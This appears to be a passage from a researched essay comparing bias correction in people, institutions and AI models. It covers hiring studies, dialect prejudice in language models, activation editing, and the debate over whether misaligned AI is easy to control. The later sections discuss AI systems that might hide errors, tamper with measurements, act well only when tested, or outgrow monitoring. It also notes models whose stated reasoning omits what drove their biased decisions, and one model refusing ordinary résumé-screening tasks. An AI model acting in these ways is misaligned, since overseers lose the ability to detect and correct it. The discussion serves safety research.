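In *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025) reviewed 38 studies of decisions such as verdicts, grades, treatments and hires. Changing the decision process consistently worked better than trying to change attitudes or awareness. The successful changes usually limited people's discretion or prompted them at the moment of judgment, for example with a fixed scoring guide. However, most of the studies used simulated decisions, and few checked whether the improvement lasted.

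A structured interview applies this idea to hiring. The interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on the same scale. In 1998, the psychologists Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth pooled earlier studies and found fairly small racial gaps in interview ratings, especially when the interviews were structured. A smaller gap doesn't prove there was less bias, because the applicants being compared may not have been equally able.

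Experimenters can make that comparison by inventing the applicants. In *Tools for fairness* (Wolgast, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017), 249 Swedish students each chose four of 12 applicants for a sales job, eight of them Swedish and four Middle Eastern. Half the students had tools for identifying what the job required and scoring each résumé against it, and they chose better applicants on average. But when the four Middle Eastern applicants were the strongest, students with the tools did not pick them significantly more often than students without. Across both groups, the Middle Eastern applicants in that case received 47% of the places, although they deserved all of them. Wolgast and colleagues conclude from this and a second experiment that structure reduces discrimination, and that it works better when recruiters are motivated to follow the procedure carefully.

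An institution can also hide an applicant's identity. The best-known evidence comes from American orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2000 the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse reported that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired. In the raw figures, however, women did worse behind a screen, which Goldin and Rouse attributed to weaker women entering those auditions. When they compared the same musicians with and without a screen, women did better with it, except in semi-final rounds, where they did worse. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates were very imprecise, and critics such as the statistician Andrew Gelman argue that the data are too noisy to support the confident claims others have made from them.

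Hiding names can also backfire. In a French experiment, the public employment service removed names and other identifying details from some of the résumés it sent to employers. The economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority applicants. The firms that volunteered for the experiment seem to have been treating minority applicants relatively well. Anonymity may also have stopped them from making allowances for gaps in work history. In a 2017 trial by the Australian government, public servants shortlisting fictitious candidates slightly favoured women when they could see the names, so hiding the names would have reduced the number of women shortlisted.

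Whether anonymity helps therefore depends on which way the recruiters were biased, so an employer has to measure that first. Anonymity also leaves systemic discrimination in place, since candidates who have less experience because of earlier discrimination still have weaker résumés when their names are removed.

### Publicity

In May 2007 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that professional basketball referees were racially biased. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that players were called for more fouls when the referees were of another race. The story spread to television and talk radio, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it.

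Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then checked whether the bias had changed. They measured it as the number of extra fouls called on a player per 48 minutes, the length of a game, when all the referees are of another race rather than the player's own.

| Seasons beginning in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
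| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias continued after the period covered by the original study, so it was not simply a chance finding or already fading. It later disappeared from the data, but Pope and colleagues found no evidence that the most biased referees had left, that their replacements were less biased or that the league had started mixing its crews more. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with the referees or changed their training or incentives.

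The statistical evidence that the bias fell is weaker than it appears in the table. The margin of error for the later period runs from about −0.17 to 0.17, so a bias nearly as large as the original 0.182 could have remained. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a shift this large between the last two periods about 8% of the time. However, a separate test on yearly estimates found a statistically significant break in 2007. Much of the change came from crews with no white referees, which were rare.

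Because the study had no comparison group, it also can't establish why the bias fell. The 2014 version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* favours the explanation that referees became aware of their bias and corrected it. The abstract of the later journal version is more cautious, and also lists pressure from the league and adjustments by the players as possible causes.

Still, researchers found a human bias here, and it then apparently disappeared for at least four seasons, at almost no cost to the institution. But referees are unusual in that they make their decisions on television, where anyone can count them. A recruiter who rejects a résumé in private faces far less scrutiny, and decades of well-publicised hiring audits have done little to reduce discrimination by employers.

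### Legal pressure

From 1965, Executive Order 11246 required US federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination. Larger contractors had to compare their workforce with the qualified people available locally, set goals for closing any shortfall and make a good-faith effort to meet them. The rule covered firms employing about a quarter of the US workforce.

*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as their firms gained and lost federal contracts at different times. It compared them with workplaces whose firms never held a contract. Before a firm's first contract, the Black share of employees was flat relative to the comparison group. Five years after it, the share had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from a typical level of about 14%. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years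 after a firm's last contract, when the affirmative action rule no longer applied.

Miller suggests that firms kept going because the rule had led them to get better at assessing applicants, by developing job tests, training personnel staff or building links with schools. Once a firm has paid for these things, it has reason to keep using them. The hope of winning another contract seems a less likely explanation, because the share rose just as much at firms that never won one as at firms that did, and employing more Black workers did not improve a firm's chances. Miller calls the evidence for better assessment suggestive and can't rule out other explanations, such as employers revising their beliefs about Black workers.

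He also describes research on police departments that courts ordered to hire by racial quota in the 1970s. The quotas raised the number of Black officers, and after the orders ended, the Black share of officers stopped growing but did not fall. None of this research compares equally qualified applicants, so it is better evidence of lasting changes in who got hired than of reduced bias.

The same federal rule seems to have stopped working later. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) found no positive effect on the share of Black workers at firms that came under the rule between 2001 and 2014. Audited workplaces complied with the law as written without making changes that affected their workforce. Another 2022 version of the paper reports that even randomly assigned audits had no effect, and suggests that enforcement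 was weak. According to Miller, the government reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Govconlaw Blog's *DOL Publishes Final Rule Implementing the Trump Administration's Policy* (2026), the Department of Labor then told its enforcement office to stop investigating under it. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the remaining rules on October 26, 2026. If Miller is right, some firms will keep the hiring methods they developed. This may be hard to check, because he relied on yearly workforce reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed to end.

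### Compared with editing a model

Training has to reach people one at a time, and the institution loses any benefit when they leave. A new procedure applies to everyone who makes the decision, including future hires. The claim that people are hard to fix is therefore well supported for retraining individuals, but much less so for changing how an institution makes decisions.

Editing a model still has advantages over giving people a new procedure. A structured procedure takes staff time for every vacancy. The students in the Swedish experiment who used the tools had to spend at least nine minutes on the job description before they opened a résumé, and then had to score all 12 applicants. A company only has to repair a model once, although finding the repair can take a lot of work, as Upstart's three-year monitorship showed. The repaired model treats the next applicant differently, whereas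 federal contractors took five years to raise the Black share of their workforce by less than a percentage point. The model also applies its new rule every time, while people may follow a procedure carelessly or only claim to follow it.

However, a repair to a model is probably easier to reverse than a change in an institution. A company can restore the old version in minutes, or bring the bias back by accident when it retrains the model on new data. The hiring methods that Miller thinks firms developed are harder to undo, because they consist of trained staff and working relationships. In either case, the law that pushes an institution to change can disappear.

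Mullainathan's supporters can reply that institutional reform is slow because every office has to adopt it. The simulated quotas for New York's bail judges, for example, would work only if a court imposed them and every judge complied. A company can in principle update its software for every customer at once.

That works when one company runs the same model for everybody. Much of the software in earlier sections is less centralised. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, Workday says its customers choose which features to switch on, and hospitals decide who qualifies for extra care at a given risk score. A vendor's update may leave those local choices unchanged. An institution with enough authority can also change human practice everywhere, as the US transplant network did when it banned the race-based kidney formula. Central control speeds up correction with or without software,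 if whoever holds it wants the change. If a vendor with a single shared model decides not to fix it, no customer gets the fix.

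## Language models whose bias survives correction

Mullainathan's argument was about programs that turn a person's details into a score. The health algorithm predicted one number, so changing the label it was trained to predict changed every score it gave. A language model can do many different tasks, such as answering a question about race, ranking two job applicants or estimating a salary, and training that removes a bias from one of these tasks may leave it in another.

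### How training can miss a bias

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and picks up prejudices from it. In the second stage, called alignment, developers adjust the model's behaviour, often using human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

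Human feedback works well against a racist answer to a question about race, because the person rating it can see what is wrong. But if the model estimates slightly lower salaries for one group, each estimate looks reasonable by itself, and the rater has no reason to mark it down. Training can therefore produce acceptable answers to questions that are obviously about race without changing the associations that affect other answers. The reward model may also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models often disfavoured texts in African American English.

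### Judging people by their dialect

Sociolinguists test for prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method for 12 language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they asked each model what a person who says each text tends to be like, then compared the probabilities it gave to a list of adjectives for the two dialects.

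When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

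| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Prompt contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The models' associations with African Americans improved greatly, but the small change in their associations with the dialect was not statistically significant. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

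The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. With a defendant's tweet as the only evidence, the models returned a guilty verdict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they gave a death sentence rather than life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These results show that dialect can change a model's decision, but they don't measure how much it would matter in a real trial, because no court decides cases this way.

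The version of the study published in *Nature*, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors. It concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English could not adequately explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice survived because developers knew to filter out and train against open racism but had no comparable measures against the subtler kind.

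### The same test on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated two versions of the same tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three models generally rated the African American English versions worse. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference grew by about 52% when the model compared the two versions side by side instead of rating them separately. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants against each other, though some other Llama models did not show the same increase. The largest differences were in traits such as articulation and sophistication, so they may partly reflect a preference for formal writing.

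In the tests described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B favoured job candidates with distinctively Black names but denied more mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the model favoured Black applicants and would not learn how it treated applicants who wrote in African American English.

The evidence from ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) is weaker. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how these models described possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, African American English made a negative adjective about 17% more probable, and all ten models showed an increase for roommates. But the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the differences in probability between someone who likes red and someone who likes blue. African American English also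 made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable for roommates, which is hard to explain as a simple stereotype. The study did not measure housing decisions.

### Associations in models that pass bias tests

GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question about people from different groups could not be answered from the information given, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a version of the Implicit Association Test. A model received a list of words and had to assign each to one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the share of each group's words that fit the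 stereotype and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. The models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Some of these associations may be weak, because a model that must choose between two groups can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. When GPT-4 had to recommend one candidate for an executive job and another for a secretarial job, it was more likely to give the secretarial job to the Black candidate. It was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias.

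The researchers also had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt, many times. When its associations in the word test were stronger, its decisions tended to be more biased, which would make the test useful as a warning. That evidence is limited, however, because it comes from one model, whose first answer could have influenced its second, and because the two tasks covered the same stereotypes.

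In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of alignment more cleanly by comparing two versions of Llama 3 70B that shared the same initial training, only one of which had been aligned. Alignment reduced the model's agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to assign such words to "black" or "white", the share it assigned to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

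The researchers then examined a smaller Llama 3 model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the word test, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours. The researchers suggest that this is why the model did not trigger the safeguards that alignment had linked to race. When they replaced those activations with ones recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white", the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

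But if the model is treating "black" as a colour, linking it to unpleasant words may be weak evidence of how it treats Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model assigned only 38.5% of the negative words to the Black names. This is a reason to doubt that alignment made the model more prejudiced against people, although alignment clearly shifted the results of the two tests in opposite directions.

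More recent results are also mixed. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI vendor, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts. The models countered stereotypes in direct questions but reproduced them in indirect ones, and the strongest stereotyping concerned characteristics that researchers seldom test. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) offers some evidence of improvement. When a description only hinted at people's groups, the bias scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini stayed close to those for prompts that named the groups. However, the models guessed more often when they should have declined to answer, so Gemini's accuracy on questions without enough information fell from 97% to 76%, and the other two models had larger drops.

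### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest correction is to tell the model not to consider race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models screening résumés. In a simple test, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups to nearly zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

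The gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Adding details from Meta's careers page raised Mistral Small's racial gap from 2 points to 11, although the instructions stayed the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when they also had to be highly selective. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it did not remove them.

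Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested in Japanese whether instructing models to ignore names and gender completely reduces bias. They converted 60 American résumés to a standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Without the instruction, the overall score was an average of 0.16 points higher with female names than with male names. With it, the difference was 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

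Removing the names almost eliminated the difference, but the design guaranteed this because the male and female versions were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's identity. When Karvonen and Marks removed names but added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Removing names can also lead a model to refuse the task, as GPT-4o did for 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests when a privacy marker replaced the name.

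Retraining has not reliably corrected the bias either. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American English version. This reduced the difference for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it compared them side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better, but their effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

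### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the activations inside four open-weight models. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers at every layer of its network. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving in a particular direction in that space may correspond to a change in the person's apparent race or gender. The edit prevents a point's position along that direction from varying between candidates:

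1. The researchers ran the model on invented scenarios about, for example, Black and white people, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to find the direction that separated the groups. They also adjusted for how much each number normally varies, which reduced the damage to some models.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction.
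4. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint along the race direction, and did the same for gender. They left the rest of the activation unchanged.

For one direction, if **v** is the original activation, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the edited activation is:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose its average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint is 2. If a word in one candidate's résumé has a value of 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 along that direction to bring it to 2. The edit also moves a value of 1.3 in another candidate's résumé to 2, so the model can no longer use that difference to tell the candidates apart.

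The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on real résumés and on clues from colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios that stated race and gender explicitly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The edit is much closer to the easy repair Mullainathan describes, because it works across many prompts without anyone having to anticipate each one.

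But the researchers had to know which attributes to look for, and they compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. An employer that uses a closed model through the developer's interface cannot make the edit. The right edit may also depend on the cause of the bias. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening a model's representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by neutralising that representation, so a repair that works for one problem might fail or do harm when applied to the other.

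### Reasons that leave out race and gender

An auditor who looks for references to race or gender in a model's written reasoning can miss bias in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where the decisions were measurably biased. They used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found no explanation that mentioned either attribute.

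They then studied Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers selected 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision. Even in these cases, the attribute never appeared in the model's reasoning.

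An auditor who read only the model's explanations would have missed this bias, but comparing the two versions of each résumé exposed it. That does not show that the model was deliberately hiding its reasons. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable when a model needs the steps to solve a difficult problem. A hiring decision doesn't require them, and a model can easily give a plausible justification for either answer.

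### Compared with people who reject prejudice

People can also sincerely reject prejudice and still discriminate. Hofmann and colleagues note that most white Americans express positive attitudes towards Black people in surveys, while their choices, such as where to live, can perpetuate racial inequality. Abdullah and Orji describe an experiment in which the same speaker telephoned landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments using African American or Chicano English than using Standard American English.

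*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) compares aligned models to people because both can give the unbiased answer while a biased association affects their decisions. The comparison is useful for describing behaviour, but Bai and colleagues warn against directly comparing models' test scores with people's. The human test measures reaction times, while theirs counts the words a model assigns to each group. Neither their test nor the résumé experiments show that a model has conscious or unconscious beliefs.

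Researchers can still run the same case through a language model as often as they like, as they can with simpler programs. They can also compare a model before and after alignment, or change one internal direction and see whether the decision changes, neither of which is possible with a recruiter.

These advantages help only if someone thinks to test the right cue and has the necessary access. A company that tests its model by varying names may miss a bias against dialect, and one that tests short prompts may miss bias that appears when it adds its own hiring criteria. Some models can also detect when they are probably being tested, which makes the results of even a well-designed test harder to interpret.

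## The argument that misaligned AI will be easy to notice and correct

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended. A mild example is a language model that judges people by their dialect even though its developers trained it to be fair. Misalignment is more worrying in systems capable enough to escape human control. Some researchers think developers will notice and correct such problems fairly easily, because an AI is much easier to test and change than a person.

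This argument resembles Mullainathan's about bias, but the researchers behind its best-known version, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, do not appear to have taken it from him. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet put her main argument for optimism in writing.

### Influencing a person and influencing an AI

Pope set out the comparison with people in *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* (2023). He considers three ways of influencing someone:

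- **Inputs.** People influence each other with arguments, offers and threats. A developer controls everything an AI receives and can try many prompts on it without the AI knowing about the earlier attempts.
- **Training.** Parents and schools shape only a small part of what a child experiences. A developer can choose all of an AI's training data, decide what to reward, and test the result in millions of situations.
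- **Direct intervention on cognition.** With people, this means crude measures such as getting someone drunk, and the law forbids most of the alternatives. AI researchers do it routinely, as Karvonen and Marks did when they edited out the signals of race and gender inside a model.

Pope adds that an AI is a better research subject than a person because researchers can restore it to exactly its earlier state after each experiment and test it again. Spending $50 million to control one person would also make little economic sense, but developers who spent that much on a method for controlling an AI could apply it to every copy.

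He also warns in the essay that if AIs are easy to control, whoever owns the most powerful ones could gain extreme power over everyone else.

Pope sees jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that users can control the model too, not that AIs are hard to control. But if a user can easily make a model produce racist text when its developer wanted it never to do so, the developer's correction has not lasted in real use.

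### White-box access

Belrose and Pope's joint essay, *AI is easy to control* (2023), put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes much of its reasoning, which relies on white-box access. This lets developers change a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, by gradient descent:

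new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A weight's slope measures how quickly the model's error would rise if that weight increased. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A single calculation gives the slopes for all the weights, so the developer can adjust all the weights together in the direction that reduces the error. Parents cannot do this to a child's brain, so they have to rely on example, reward and punishment, and the child may do the opposite of what they want.

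Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would also tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network that carried the plan could do more useful work. They expect an AI to learn human values early, since children learn them within a few years. They argue that an AI that learned morality before it became powerful would want to help people keep it moral. They extend the argument to superhuman systems by claiming that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation".

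A common objection is that training only teaches an AI to play a nicer character, without making it adopt the intended goal. Belrose replies that adopting a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so whether an AI has adopted the goal depends on how its training generalises, which researchers can study.

### Later defenders

Garriga-Alonso (2025) defends a similar view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He argues that models learn what is good and bad from human writing, and that further training easily moves them towards the good. Developers can then use an aligned model to help supervise and align its successor. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British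 government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is optimistic but more cautious. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that simple interventions have been very effective at making models behave better. He thinks people may only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to work out how to align superintelligence. But he says developers have been working "on easy mode", because they can still read and understand what their models produce.

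### The two arguments side by side

The table sets out what each argument has to assume.

| Premise | Biased algorithms | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigators can put any question to the system | They can run any applicant's file and change one entry | They can give the AI any input, restore it and try again |
| 2. They know the right question | They know which groups to compare and what to hold fixed | They can work out which situations might lead to harmful behaviour |
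| 3. The answer is representative | A stored program gives the same file the same score in a test and in use | The AI behaves in tests as it would when it had a real chance to do harm |
| 4. The system can be changed | Engineers can replace the label, inputs or training data | Developers can adjust the weights or intervene on the AI's internal workings |
| 5. The owner will change it | A manufacturer cooperates or a regulator compels it | Every developer of a sufficiently dangerous AI does so |
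| 6. There is time | The argument sets no deadline | Developers correct the AI before it can prevent them, with help from earlier AIs |

Both arguments are strongest on how easily people can test and change an AI system. But both also depend on someone knowing what to test for and on the system's owner being willing to act. These assumptions were often weak in the bias cases. Auditors who varied only names could miss a bias against a dialect, and there appears to be no public record that Optum replaced its cost label.

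A misaligned AI would have to be corrected before it became able to prevent its own correction. By contrast, the kidney formula adjusted for race for 22 years, and the transplant network could still ban it and credit patients for lost waiting time. Tests for misalignment also have to meet a higher standard than tests for bias. Kleinberg and colleagues could assume that a hiring program has no hidden agenda, but a misaligned AI might have one and behave well because it recognised the test.

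The comparison with people is also less useful in the argument about misaligned AI. An employer choosing between a biased recruiter and a biased program needs to know which is easier to correct, but a developer deciding whether to release a very powerful AI needs to know whether correction will be reliable enough. An AI could be far easier to control than any person and still be too dangerous to release, because it might be able to do far more harm.

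### Seeing the weights and understanding them

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks white-box access gives less control than Belrose and Pope suggest. He writes in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what happens inside it, and that research is closing the gap slowly. Byrnes gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana". A developer can see every weight involved, but might need decades to find a satisfying explanation for the answer.

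Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood what he and Belrose meant by white-box access. They meant the ability to use gradient descent, which works even if the developer has no idea how the model functions. This is a good answer about correction, but it does not solve the problem of detection, because gradient descent only improves the score that developers choose. If nobody has noticed a kind of bad behaviour, such as a bias in salary estimates that human raters miss, the score may not penalise it.

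Sam Marks, later Karvonen's co-author, raised a related problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. People reward behaviour that looks good to them, so training could teach an AI to hide its errors or tamper with the measurements people rely on. An AI might also behave well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Belrose and Pope expect training to remove such a plan because the plan wastes capacity. Marks does not think researchers understand training well enough to count on that.

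Soares also doubts that researchers will understand AI systems in time to align them. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he predicts that they will find a mess inside these systems. Understanding it would help them direct an AI towards chosen aims, but would also reveal inefficiencies, which he expects to be easier to spot. Someone could then use the findings to build a more capable AI before anyone knew how to align it. Pope's argument partly avoids this problem because gradient descent doesn't require understanding the system, but methods that do require it still face the problem.

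Even a well-tested theory of how an AI behaves might fail the first time the AI had a real opportunity to subvert human control. Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which passed many tests but failed at high energies. Developers could stage a fake opportunity, but he expects a capable AI to tell it from a real one. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can survive many failures and learn from them. He does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive and progress has been smooth.

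They also disagree about whether an AI that understands human values will act on them. Soares says an AI will obviously be able to work out what people want, but may not care. Its aims might match theirs in training and diverge later, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they went on to invent birth control. Pope considers evolution too different from AI training to support the comparison. He says the essay claimed that an AI would become aligned before it became capable of destroying civilisation, because values are easy to learn and to base decisions on. If he is right that alignment comes first, the deadline matters much less.

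### AIs that keep learning

Byrnes objects that the essay's evidence comes from language models, while future AI may work differently. He expects powerful AI to resemble the brain and to keep changing its weights as it thinks. Choosing its inputs might then give developers less control than Pope suggests, because the AI could work out something important without any new information, as a person can while lying in bed. Anything new the AI learned, even from reading a newspaper, would also call earlier test results into question.

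Belrose replied that developers could let the AI keep learning during tests in different environments and see how it changed. Unstable learning would make an AI less useful as well as less safe, so critics need to explain why its alignment would suffer more, and why nobody would notice. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, added that someone who had studied a person closely for a year could still predict them fairly well after they read the paper. Byrnes answered that the better comparison is whether a person's values can change over several years, because he expects AIs to learn new jobs long after release.

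Belrose's proposal works best if the AI learns similar things in tests and in use. An AI that never stopped learning would have no final version to test. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Upstart changed its lending model before the monitor had finished analysing it, but each update was a fixed program that someone could test before release.

### Competition and the willingness to act

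Byrnes would still be pessimistic if developers had an easy technical solution, because some developers might not use it. He expects someone to build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, perhaps to make money or win a war, or because they trust a safeguard that does not work. The outcome would then depend on whether well-controlled AIs could defend against it.

Belrose replied that the 1% estimate excludes deliberate misuse. She also argued that good people have more or less kept bad people under control for millennia, so good AIs should be able to control rogue ones. Another commenter cited the transatlantic slave trade as a reason to doubt how well that has worked. Belrose weakly expects defence to have the advantage, mainly because she thinks AI will centralise power, which is the same outcome Pope warned about.

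Developers may also be slow to correct an AI even when they want to. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming and does not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. But a model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, following instructions and speaking several languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting any of the others, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. Developers can adjust filters outside the model more quickly, but filters cannot solve every problem.

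An owner's reluctance to correct its AI is more serious here than in the bias cases, because a single developer that released a dangerous AI could harm everyone, whereas a lender that rejects a fairer model harms its own applicants. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation.

### From one generation to the next

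Marks accepts many of the advantages that Belrose and Pope describe, including white-box access and better control over training. He is also very optimistic about staying safe with language models that are not much smarter than the smartest people. He worries about AIs far beyond that level. Developers would align them in a laboratory and then release them into a world where many of their interactions, including those with other AIs, would be hard to monitor.

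Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the essay does cover such systems when it claims that each generation can help control the next. He thinks the claim holds if each generation can ensure that its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense. It does not clearly hold if developers can only use monitoring and other safeguards to stop the successor from causing a catastrophe while it works for them. The safeguards could succeed for several generations and then fail if every AI smarter than people is secretly misaligned and turns on them once its work becomes too hard for them to oversee.

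Small risks in each generation can also add up. If each generation has a 99% chance of being aligned given that the previous one was, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that all of the next ten generations are aligned is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require each generation to have about a 99.9% chance. Repairing failures would improve the odds, but only if people or trustworthy AIs noticed them in time.

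Greenblatt still thinks the weaker kind of control is valuable, because AIs at roughly human level could speed up safety research. But he warned in 2023 that running huge numbers of them at high speed could carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, perhaps 15%, on the default path. Marks agreed that the claim about generations was probably his main disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked for a stronger argument than a feeling that iterative design should work.

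Garriga-Alonso answers that each new model will be only slightly smarter than the aligned model supervising it. For most of its training it will be less capable than its supervisor, so developers can establish its values early. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, replied that the gap between successive models may grow. Another commenter disagreed, noting that some measures of capability rise steadily, so the size of the gap depends on which measure is used.

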